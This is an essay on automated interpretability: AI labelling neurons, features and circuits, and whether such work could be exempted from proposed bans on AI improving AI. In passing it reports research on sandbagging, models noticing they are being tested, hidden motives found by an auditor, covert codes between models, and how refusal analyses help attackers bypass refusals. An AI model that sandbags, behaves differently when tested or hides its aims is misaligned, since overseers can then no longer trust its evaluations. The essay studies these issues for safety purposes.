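# Automated interpretability as a test of exempting AI-driven safety research from bans on AI improving AI

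## What would be exempted, and why interpretability is the test

Automated interpretability is the use of AI models to explain the internal workings of AI models. Researchers have one model, the explainer model, examine the internal activity of another, the subject model, and describe in ordinary language what its parts seem to do. Much of the interest comes from people in AI safety, who hope to find faults that a model's answers alone would not show. The work now also matters to policy, because campaigners and some legislators want to stop or slow the use of AI to build better AI, and many of them would exempt safety research. Such an exemption needs a workable line between research that makes AI safer and research that makes it more capable.

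### What a ban would forbid

These proposals target recursive self-improvement, or RSI. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes it as an AI system creating a better AI system, which creates a better one in turn, and so on. The idea stayed theoretical for half a century after the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about it in 1965. Now there are attempts to measure its early stages. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that the evaluation organisation METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress on benchmarks in one year. METR also estimated that AI help with coding accounted for 80% of the speed-up. It called the estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence behind it.

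Ban RSI, a campaign that rallied outside Anthropic's offices in November 2026, proposes a simple ban. Large AI companies could keep using today's models in their research, but nothing more powerful. Developers would have to give stronger models safeguards against doing AI research, even when used inside the company, much as current safeguards block help with hacking. Testers would attack the safeguards to show that they hold. Progress would continue at its present pace. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) was milder and urged governments to limit self-improvement until it can be done safely, with a common threshold that independent bodies verify. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that bills in the US and Britain would target superintelligent AI itself.

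*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a much stricter draft treaty that would restrict the research itself, whoever does it. It argues that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. After three years, a developer could reach the same level with a twenty-seventh of the chips, so inspectors who count chips would have to look for ever smaller clusters. A single discovery can save more than a year of typical progress does. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

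There is no settled definition of when self-improvement begins. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether it begins when a coding agent improves a training pipeline, or when the agent also runs the experiments and selects the best results. Conitzer encountered the same difficulty in a working group on the subject in October 2026, because self-improvement already exists if the term includes an accelerated process that still has some human steps. A broad definition would also cover much safety research, since safety researchers use the same agents.

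### Why safety researchers want an exemption

The draft treaty shows why a ban needs an exemption. One of its possible conditions for lifting the halt is a strong field of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue what people intend) with a years-long record of solved problems. Someone has to build that record during the halt, and AI is becoming useful for that work.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) gives an idea of how useful AI-driven safety research can be. The study built research agents from the model Claude Opus 4.8 and had each devise further training to correct one known fault in a model, such as deception or sycophancy. The best of the agents' methods outperformed ideas from 28 human researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety and had up to eight hours each. But the comparison favours the agents, because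 each human submitted only one idea, while the agents could improve their benchmark scores by trial and error.

Some safety researchers distrust the plan to hand safety research over to AI. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research agents could produce badly misleading evidence of safety without intending sabotage, because they share weights and training data and so tend to make the same mistakes, which people will find harder to spot. Conitzer considers fully automated alignment research close to a contradiction in terms, because building the automated researcher would be the last alignment work that humans did. These objections have less force against letting an AI help people look inside a model, and Conitzer favours getting some help from AI.

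Exempting agents like the ones built on Claude Opus 4.8 is also difficult because they produce a retrained model. An inspector watching the computers would see an AI training an AI, which is what the ban targets. An interpretability agent, by contrast, can finish its work by writing a paragraph of text.

### The parts of a model

In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a University of Oxford research agenda, Barez imagines a family doctor who consults a medical AI. For example, the AI might advise against surgery for a 72-year-old who is otherwise fit, and the doctor might ask why.

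Inside the model, the patient's notes become lists of numbers, which pass through many layers of small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a stored number called a weight, adds up the results and, in the simplest design, passes on the total if it is above zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The number a neuron passes on is its activation, which changes with the input. Suppose a neuron has weights of 1 on signals for "number above 50" and "years of age", and subtracts a fixed 1 from the total. "72 years old" might produce signals of 0.9 and 0.8, for an activation of 0.7. "72 hospital beds" would produce 0.9 and 0, for a total of -0.1, so the neuron would pass nothing on.

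Real neurons are seldom easy to label. One that becomes active at "patient age 72" might track age, medical risk, or any number above 50, as Barez points out, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that each stand for one recognisable concept. For example, two neurons could carry three features if smoking activated the first, diabetes activated the second, and old age activated both equally. If both neurons had an activation of 1, the patient might be old, or might be a diabetic who smokes.

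A sparse autoencoder is a tool for choosing between such readings. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activity as a few active features out of many. In a common version, training minimises

loss = |x − (f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …)|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

where x is the activity of the neurons, each d is the pattern for one feature (scaled to length one), each f is the strength of that feature, never below zero, and λ is the price of using features at all. The first term punishes a poor reconstruction and the second punishes a long or heavy list. For the two neurons that both read 1, "old age" alone rebuilds the activity perfectly at a strength of about 1.41. "Smoking" plus "diabetes" also rebuilds it perfectly, at a total of 2. The cheaper reading wins. That is a sensible bet if diabetic smokers are rare, and it is wrong about a diabetic smoker of thirty, so a feature's label remains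 a hypothesis until someone tests it.

A circuit is a set of connected internal parts that together carry out one task. In the doctor's case, the old-age feature might feed a surgical-risk feature in a later layer, which lowers the score for "recommend surgery". To check this, a researcher can set the old-age feature to zero and see whether the advice changes. The researcher can also test whether the model is responding to age or to other risk factors by trying a young patient with many risk factors and an elderly patient with few. In automated interpretability, an AI proposes the labels, designs these tests and runs them.

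Descriptive work only reads a model's internals, while interventional work changes them. Steering adds to or subtracts from the model's activity while it runs, for instance to weaken its representation of old age during one consultation. Editing changes selected weights, so that the model treats age differently from then on. The distinction is not sharp, because setting a feature to zero to test a circuit is a small intervention, even though the researcher only wants an explanation and leaves the weights unchanged.

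### Why interpretability looks harmless, and why that is disputed

The first argument for exempting interpretability research is that it produces explanations of a model without making the model more capable. For example, a doctor might learn that the model counted age as a surgical risk, but the model is no more capable than before. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the branch of the field that tries to reverse-engineer a model's computations, gives this argument some support. It found that interpretability had historically had little effect on capabilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) opposes restricting the research even though it calls the techniques inherently dual-use. Its example is a published analysis of how a model refuses dangerous requests, which an attacker could use to get around the refusal.

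That argument concerns attackers, but a ban on self-improvement is meant to prevent capability gain, which means models can do more or can do the same things at lower cost. The worry here is that engineers will use a better understanding of models to improve them.

The same 2024 review listed recent exceptions, in which interpretability research did help improve AI. One was the discovery of scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training data. That example is doubtful, since researchers found those laws by training many models and comparing their errors, without examining the models' internals. The other two examples are better. Studies of induction heads, components that continue a repeated pattern, inspired new architectures such as H3. The logit lens, a way of reading a model's provisional answer from its middle layers, inspired methods that save computation by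 stopping the model early if its answer has already settled.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field's unsolved problems, treats such gains as goals and lists faster inference (the running of a finished model) and better training among the possible applications. In the doctor's case, if a circuit shows that some parts of the model contribute nothing to its medical answers, an engineer could remove them to make the model cheaper to run. If the model confuses old age with smoking and diabetes, an engineer could add training cases that separate them. The second repair would remove an unfair assumption about older patients and also make the model a better diagnostician, and there is no obvious way to get one effect without the other.

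The survey's policy questions also bear on both safety and capabilities. Several are plainly about safety, such as whether interpretability can reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming on a test. Another is how interpretability might improve "capability elicitation", or getting a model to show everything it can do. Evaluators need this because a test that understates a model's abilities also understates its dangers, but a product team could use the same technique to get better work out of the model. The survey also lists how to limit the downside risks of interpretability research as an open problem.

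Some researchers are also impatient with explanation for its own sake. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) calls work actionable if its insights guide decisions towards goals outside interpretability, and it names enhanced performance as one such goal, along with improved safety and better-judged trust. Barez complains that most studies only analyse a model and report the findings. The Oxford agenda sets out eight research questions, which run from guessing at a mechanism, through locating and testing it, to correcting the model and checking the correction.

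Its central component is an "investigator" model, which learns to answer questions about the medical model's activations. If the doctor objects that hair colour should have no bearing on surgery, a separate agent turns the objection into a question, "Is hair colour influencing this decision?", and a required answer, "No". The system then adjusts the medical model's weights until the investigator gives that answer. Barez wants these corrections to be permanent, and suggests reusing the accumulated questions and answers as training data for future models. The agenda presents all of this as a proposal. But in the system it describes, reading a model is the first step in improving that model, and an exemption for "interpretability" without further definition would cover the whole system.

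### What changes when an AI does the interpreting

Human researchers did the studies of induction heads that led to new architectures, so whether an interpretability finding helped to build a better model is a separate question from whether an AI made the finding. A correct label for the old-age feature is equally useful to an engineer whether a person or an AI wrote it.

An AI author changes the speed and volume of the work. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers extracted millions of features from one of the company's production models. At five minutes a feature, a person would need about 83,000 hours, or about forty working years, to label one million of them. Explainer models can split the work and run in parallel. Suppose that one label in ten thousand gives an engineer a usable idea. A person who writes 250 labels a year would produce about one such label in a forty-year career, while an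 automated system that writes a million would produce about a hundred.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* made the same connection in 2024, warning that automating interpretability might enable rapid self-improvement. The speed also depends on who does the building and training, because ideas have no effect until someone builds and trains models that use them. People's time limits the pace of that work, but less so if AI agents do it too.

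The legal importance of who does the research depends on the kind of ban. Ban RSI's proposal would let people interpret models freely, so an exemption is needed only when a powerful AI does the work. The draft treaty restricts certain research regardless of who carries it out, so under the treaty the content of a finding matters more than who produced it.

### Three ways to write the exemption

A purpose test exempts a project if its aim is to make AI safer. The test could fail because a company can describe almost any improvement in reliability as safety work, and even when the aim is sincere, other people can use the results for other purposes.

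Under an activity test, an exemption depends on what the researchers and their AI systems do. The test might allow them to read a model's internals but forbid them to change its weights. It could go wrong because reading the internals, though harmless in itself, can produce a finding that an engineer needs for the next model.

Under an effect test, a regulator would judge research by whether it raises AI capabilities. This comes closest to what the ban is meant to prevent, but it could go wrong because the effect may appear in another company's model, years after the regulator has to decide.

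Ban RSI combines two of these tests. It would let people use powerful AI for monitoring and for research on making AI safer, which is a purpose test, so long as the work "clearly" does not make AI more powerful, which is an effect test. An AI that labels the old-age feature for the doctor passes the purpose and activity tests. Whether it passes the effect test depends on how strictly "clearly" is read, because nobody can be certain when the AI writes the label that no engineer will ever use it to make AI more powerful. An AI that goes on to correct the medical model still passes the purpose test, but it fails an activity test that forbids changes to the weights, and it probably fails the effect test too if the corrected model gives better medical advice.

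## Language models that label neurons and features

Labelling a model's parts is the simplest form of automated interpretability. Researchers used to do it by hand, which was too slow for large networks. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to label every neuron in the older and much smaller GPT-2. OpenAI described the project as part of a plan to automate alignment research.

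### Explain, simulate, score

*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes how the researchers ran 50,000 passages through GPT-2 and recorded each neuron's activation on every token (a word or a piece of a word). For each neuron, they kept the 20 passages with the strongest activations. They gave those passages and the activations to GPT-4, which wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responded to.

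A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, then received the explanation and a passage without the activations, and predicted how active the neuron would be on each token. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly together and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose GPT-4 gives a neuron the label "a person's age", and the test passage is "She is 72 years old". With activations on a scale from 0 to 10, the sums might look like this:

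| Token | Real | Predicted | Real minus its mean (3) | Predicted minus its mean (2) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0 | 0 | −3 | −2 | 6 |
| is | 0 | 0 | −3 | −2 | 6 |
| 72 | 8 | 10 | 5 | 8 | 40 |
| years | 5 | 0 | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| old | 2 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 |

The products add up to 50, the squares of the fourth column to 48, and the squares of the fifth to 80, so the score is 50 / √(48 × 80), or about 0.81. The simulator did not predict that the neuron would stay active on "years" and "old", which lowers the score.

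But the label "any number" would lead to the same predictions on this passage and also score 0.81. The scores differ only if the researchers add a passage such as "The ward has 72 beds", on which the neuron stays inactive. Over all ten tokens, "a person's age" scores 0.82 and "any number" scores 0.47. A score therefore depends heavily on which texts the researchers use.

GPT-2 has 307,200 neurons. OpenAI found explanations that scored at least 0.8 for over 1,000 of them, or roughly one in 300, and considered most of those neurons "not very interesting". The vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Scores were lower for neurons in later layers and fell sharply in larger subject models. They rose slowly with better explainer models, but GPT-4 still wrote worse explanations than people did.

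In one layer, the average score was 0.147 on a mixture of strongly activating and random passages. The researchers then looked for weighted combinations of neurons that GPT-4 could explain better, by repeatedly writing an explanation and adjusting the combination to fit it. The average rose to 0.718. That figure overstates how well the method works, because the researchers adjusted the combinations to raise the same score they reported. Still, the result suggested that single neurons might be the wrong thing to label.

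OpenAI also raised the scores by training subject models with a different activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's total input into its output. So even this first project led researchers to change a model's architecture, though their aim was to make the model easier to explain, not more capable.

### Labels that predict well and explain badly

Correlation measures whether a label predicts when a neuron is active, not how the neuron affects the rest of the model. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences. The label "full stops" would score well in both cases.

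Bills and colleagues had a better score for this purpose, but it was expensive to compute. They replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measured how much GPT-2's predictions of the next token changed. They then did the same with the neuron's average activation, which carries no information about the text:

ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with average activation)

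If the average activation shifts the predictions by 0.10 and the simulated activations shift them by 0.04, the score is 0.6. The researchers found that correlation was a reasonable stand-in for this score and mostly used that instead.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's labels more strictly, checking whether each neuron was active on all the texts that fitted its label and on no others. It also intervened on the neurons to see whether they affected how GPT-2 handled the concept in the label. Even the labels given with the most confidence had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little or no causal effect. Atkinson and Feucht add that many of the best-scoring explanations are extremely vague. They conclude that the hard problems are conceptual, in that nobody knows which units to interpret or what form an interpretation should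 take.

These faults are serious for a developer who wants to change a model. For example, switching off the "full stops" neuron to fix the capital letters may leave the model unable to count its sentences.

### Cheaper scores for millions of features

Researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would give them units that each had one meaning. But an autoencoder can have millions of features, and scoring a label by simulation requires a prediction for every token of every test passage. The research group EleutherAI built an open-source pipeline to label features on that scale. Its paper, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, introduced five new ways to score a label, including detection and fuzzing.

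In detection, a judge model receives the label and a passage, and gives only a yes-or-no answer on whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. Suppose the judge sees 12 passages that activate the age feature and 12 that do not. It answers yes for ten passages, nine of which do activate the feature. Its precision, the share of its yes answers that are correct, is 9/10. Its recall, the share of the active passages that it found, is 9/12. The two are usually combined into the F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum, or 0.82 here.

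In fuzzing, the researchers mark some of the tokens in each passage, and the judge decides whether the marks are in the right places. This catches some labels that detection would let through. For a feature that activates on people's ages, the label "medical notes" might do well at detection, since many passages that give someone's age are medical notes. It would do badly at fuzzing, because it would not help the judge decide whether "72" or "patient" activated the feature.

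Both scores are still tests of prediction, so a label can pass them while describing only something that tends to occur alongside the real cause. OpenAI had admitted the same weakness in its own method.

### Agents that test rival labels

AI agents can also try to disprove a label by writing new texts that should activate the neuron if the label is right, and others that should not. An early example was MAIA, an agent built on a version of GPT-4 that could process images. According to Atkinson and Feucht, it generated or edited pictures, checked how a neuron in an image model responded, and used the result to plan its next experiment. Its builders also tested it on artificial neurons whose correct labels they knew, and human judges slightly preferred MAIA's labels to those written by people.

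Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) built a similar system for language models, described in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*. The agent starts with one or more candidate labels. For each, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, then runs them all through the subject model. It ranks the labels on seven measures, including detection and fuzzing, and revises them where they did worst. If several labels with different meanings do about equally well, the agent reports them all and flags the feature as having more than one meaning.

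One feature's original label described "knowledge and understanding expressions" in technology and troubleshooting. The agent's tests showed that the feature responded to informal French, which happened to come from discussions of technical problems. All four revised labels mentioned French and outranked the original.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised label ranked first for 64% of 1,600 features with GPT-4o mini, 79% of 300 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% of 60 with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because each original label was compared with up to four revised ones. If all five were equally good, a revised label would rank first 80% of the time by chance. The agents also revised the labels using the same seven measures that determined which label ranked first. The French example is more convincing because anyone can check it by reading the texts.

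The system can optionally steer the subject model with the feature to test whether the output changes. By default, this test does not count towards the ranking, so the top-ranked label is still the one that best predicts when the feature is active.

A second agent in the system finds features to label. A user can ask for features related to Spanish or explosives, and the agent compares the subject model's activity on relevant and irrelevant prompts. The first search is broad, and a judge model then discards at least 96% of the candidates. Finding features matters as much for research speed as labelling them, because a researcher with a question about a model often doesn't know which of its thousands of features to look at.

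### Models trained to put activations into words

The next step was to train models specifically for labeling. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) inserts a feature's pattern from the sparse autoencoder into the internal activity of a language model and trains the model to respond with a description. The trained model can label features it was not trained on, without anyone having to search a large body of text for passages that activate them.

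Natural language autoencoders do not need a list of features either. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed them at Anthropic and describe them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). The method uses three copies of a model. The subject model stays unchanged. The verbalizer receives the subject model's activations at one point in a text and writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor produces an estimate of the original activations from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the verbalizer for text that leads to a close reconstruction.

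The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

After initial training on summarising text, the system scored about 0.3 to 0.4. Full training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8. A score of 0.7 means the reconstruction has 30% of the error that always guessing the average activations would give.

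This reward does not require the text to be true or even readable. The initial training on summaries teaches the verbalizer to write ordinary English, and a penalty discourages it from drifting away from that. The researchers also checked for a private code between the verbalizer and the reconstructor. When they paraphrased the explanations, changed their order and translated them into French, the reconstructions got only slightly worse.

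There is good evidence that the explanations contain real information. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme for "grab it", the explanation indicated that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers edited the explanation to be about a mouse, had the reconstructor turn both versions back into activations, and steered Claude with the difference. Claude then ended on a different word about half the time, usually "mouse" or "house".

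The explanations also contain made-up details. For the rabbit poem, one mentioned a line about wearing a white jacket that wasn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and that claims that recurred at several points in a text were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

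Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, raise a more basic objection. A good reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to pick out the right activations, but not that it describes what those activations do. Similarly, a hospital number lets a doctor retrieve the right patient's file without describing the patient's illness.

The objection matters most for claims that nobody can check against the text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the explanations indicated Claude knew it was being tested in 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The researchers also made test prompts more realistic and steered Claude towards or away from awareness of being tested, and the measure changed as they expected. Šekrst and Geld accept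 that something inside the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use. But it could be a representation of the prompts' artificial style or formatting, and the explanation would still describe it as a belief about being tested.

Anthropic advises reading the explanations for their themes and confirming any finding by another method. Others are trying to make the explanations more accurate. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) splits the task into two stages and trains a model to prefer better descriptions. A model with about four billion weights trained this way outperformed explainers built from the larger models being explained.

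The tool can be useful despite these errors. In one experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden motive, then gave it to an AI auditor. The auditor found the motive 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder, and less than 3% of the time without one.

The method is also hard to classify under an exemption based on activities. The subject model's weights never change, so a rule against changing them would allow the work. But to get the explanations, researchers must train two more copies of an advanced model by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. An inspector monitoring the computers would have difficulty distinguishing this training from ordinary AI development.

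### Whether single neurons were readable all along

Researchers moved from neurons to features partly because their labels for neurons scored poorly in 2023. Several researchers have recently argued that neurons were more readable than those scores suggested. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis for tracing a model's computations as sparse autoencoder features.

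Cammarata made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata had started the GPT-4 labelling project at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Neurons in recent models can have negative as well as positive activations, and Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. By a preliminary estimate, about 90% of these sides in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

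The 2023 project had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. That figure is not directly comparable with the 90%, because the models and standards differ, and Cammarata warns that the 90% depends on what counts as one job. Part of the difference comes from better tools. For example, one neuron responds to the *Titanic* and also appeared to have unrelated jobs. Often it was detecting that the next word would be "boat", which an earlier tool had missed because it used only the preceding words.

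*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, has more systematic evidence. Research agents experimented on the neurons of another Qwen model and wrote descriptions of them. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would activate in a passage. But the activating passages were compared with random text, which makes the task easier. For example, a judge given only the description "responds to people's ages" can rule out a page about car engines.

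In a second, harder test in the same paper, the researchers switched off a neuron, which made the subject model's predictions worse, and then put back activations that a model had simulated from the neuron's description. In passages where the neuron was strongly active, this reversed 73% of the repairable damage, which shows that the descriptions capture much of what the neurons contribute. The test resembles the 2023 ablation score.

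Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, came to a similar view at Anthropic in November. They looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model activates for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". The existing automated label described when the neuron was active but did not mention John.

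*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) dissents. It measures how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. Even if each neuron has a simple label, a person would still have to read a great many labels for every token.

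Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so monitoring only the written text may miss misbehaviour. Anthropic also needs to find out why its models have misbehaved in real incidents. A year earlier, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described a similar change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

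The new priorities do not contradict Cammarata, since a network could be readable and still take too long to read. But they affect what an exemption would have to cover, because a team looking for the cause of a fault usually wants it fixed, whereas a catalogue of a model's neurons can go unused.

### What a developer can do with a label

Labels mainly help developers find relevant neurons. A developer worried about how a medical model treats old age can search the labels instead of inspecting every neuron, and then choose which neurons to steer. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons partly by their automated descriptions and used them to find harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. The labels spared the researchers some training,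 but they did not improve the subject model's performance.

MAIA is a small example of an AI's interpretability work leading to a better classifier. Its builders applied it to an image model trained to recognise dog breeds, where the background of a picture can mislead the model. MAIA picked out neurons that responded to one breed wherever the dog was. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on those neurons alone, and it outperformed one trained on all the neurons. But the improvement required this further training, and the experiment used a dataset on which models do better if they ignore the background.

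The closest case in a commercial language model comes from natural language autoencoders. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The autoencoders' explanations suggested that the model persistently represented the user's first language as Russian, well before anything in the prompt pointed to it. The researchers suspected a fault in the training data, searched for it, and found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated answers.

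Anthropic cites this as one way it has used the method "to improve Claude's safety and reliability". The AI wrote the explanations, while people formed the hypothesis and found the bad data. Removing that data would improve the product for users but would not teach Claude to do anything new. It would count as a capability gain only if the law treats reliability as a capability.

None of these projects documents a language model that became more capable because of labels alone, and some of the findings that look most useful to an engineer did not depend on labels. For example, when Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in their subject model, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They did not need to know what any of the neurons meant to learn this. An engineer who could predict which activations would be weak might be able to skip them and run the model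 with less compute. The Chinese developer Qwen also had to do more than label its Qwen-Scope features when it used them to improve its own models.

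## Agents that find and explain circuits

A circuit describes how several parts of a model work together to produce a result, whereas a label describes a single part. To find a circuit, researchers treat the model as a graph, in which the nodes are the model's components and the edges carry one component's output to another. Most edges make little difference to any particular task, so researchers interfere with the edges and keep those that affect the result.

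### Cutting connections one at a time

Researchers used to do this largely by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. One of their test cases was the sentence "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 completes with a number above 17. They paired it with an altered sentence in which the first year ends in 01, so that GPT-2 has no reason to avoid the lower numbers. To cut an edge, ACDC replaces the signal on it with the signal from the altered sentence. It then measures how far the model's predictions have moved:

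D = sum of p × ln(p / q) over all possible next tokens

where p is a token's probability in the intact model and q is its probability after the cuts. D is zero if nothing has changed. ACDC starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each component it tries cutting every incoming edge, and it makes a cut permanent if D rises by less than a chosen threshold.

Imagine a model with only three components. A responds to "17", B responds to "war", and C, in a later layer, makes larger numbers more likely. The intact model gives a 90% chance to a number above 17. With a threshold of 0.05, and counting only two outcomes (above 17 or not), the search might go like this:

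| Edge | Chance of a number above 17 after the cut | D | Rise in D | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C to output | 50% | 0.368 | 0.368 | Keep |
| B to output | 89% | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | Cut |
| A to output | 88% | 0.0020 | 0.0015 | Cut |
| B to C | 86% | 0.0073 | 0.0053 | Cut |
| A to C | 52% | 0.337 | 0.330 | Keep |

Two of the five edges survive, and the circuit runs from A through C to the output.

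The smallest GPT-2 model has about 32,000 edges at the level of detail that Conmy and colleagues used. For the sentence about the war, ACDC kept 68 of them. Human researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and the edges covered all five types of component in the published circuit. But that circuit has 262 edges, so ACDC either missed most of it or left out edges that the researchers had included unnecessarily. Nobody knows which, because the only circuit to check ACDC's result against is the researchers' own.

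In another test, GPT-2 completes a sentence in which John and Mary go to a shop and Mary gives a bottle of milk to someone. It correctly names John. ACDC took eight minutes to find nine attention heads (components that move information between tokens), all of which belong to the 26-head circuit that people had already published. It missed heads that make the correct answer less likely, and when the researchers lowered the threshold to catch them, it also returned heads that nobody had documented. The results depended heavily on such settings. A person still had to choose the behaviour, the sentences, the level of detail and the threshold, and then work out what the components ACDC found did.

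### Attribution graphs

ACDC reruns the model for every edge it tests. Attribution graphs avoid this by calculating the influence of each connection. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used them in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They first trained a stand-in for the model's neurons, made up of 30 million features that are easier to interpret. Each graph also includes "error nodes" for whatever the stand-in fails to reproduce.

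In its simplest form, the calculation for one prompt is

contribution = activation of the earlier feature × strength of its connection to the later one

A "Dallas" feature with an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.6 to a "Texas" feature contributes 1.2 to the "Texas" feature. The researchers discard the features and connections that contribute little, then group related features by hand into "supernodes".

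For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph had a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" together to "Austin". It also had a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues tested the longer path by suppressing the "Texas" features in Claude and activating "California" features found with a prompt about Oakland. Claude then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the path because the swap changed the activity of Claude itself, rather than that of the stand-in the graph describes.

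The method gave the researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even in those examples the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The researchers warn that the method would very likely miss computations that matter for safety.

### Language models that read the graphs

Sorting and labelling the features in one graph can take a researcher one to two hours. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave the job to GPT-5 mini, which described each feature and sorted the descriptions into groups. This cost 3 to 61 cents per graph, depending on the graph's size. For 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas, it found a group for the intermediate step, such as "Texas". Suppressing that group made the correct answer less likely, and doubling the group's activity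 made the correct answer more likely.

The same pipeline did badly on arithmetic, where its groups were too coarse to capture the known structure. It groups features only by their descriptions, not by where they are in the model or how they connect.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead groups neurons by which words of the prompt drive them and which answers they make more likely. An explainer model then describes each group. On eight groups from the Dallas circuit, the AI's descriptions predicted the effect of the prompt's words about as well as a human expert's did (a correlation of 0.77 against 0.78). They predicted the effect on the answer better (0.81 against 0.65), though the AI had an advantage because only the best of its 20 attempts counted. When the researchers switched off a group labelled "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" fell from 96.5% to 52.7%, and that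 of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. A third method, in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), sorts features by explicit thresholds, so a researcher can check and edit each decision.

Circuits can also improve the labels of single features. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) studied a feature in a Gemma model that activates on words with no obvious connection. They traced which earlier words the attention heads drew on and found that the feature responds to things the text has already mentioned or points to with words like "this" or "former". Another feature activates on the word "on", but its main effect is to make the model continue with "the basis of". A label that described only when the feature activates would miss that effect.

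Their second method, which needs no language model, reads a feature's strongest connections directly from the weights, then checks that the words they point to activate the feature. This produced a confirmed description for 59% of features in GPT-2, 33% in Gemma and 25% in a Llama model. The method works only for features that respond to particular words regardless of context. For those features, the descriptions were generally about as good as ones based on activations. But steering a single feature rarely moved Gemma's output towards the concept in its description, whichever method produced the description. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest intervening on whole circuits instead.

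### Testing agents on circuits with known answers

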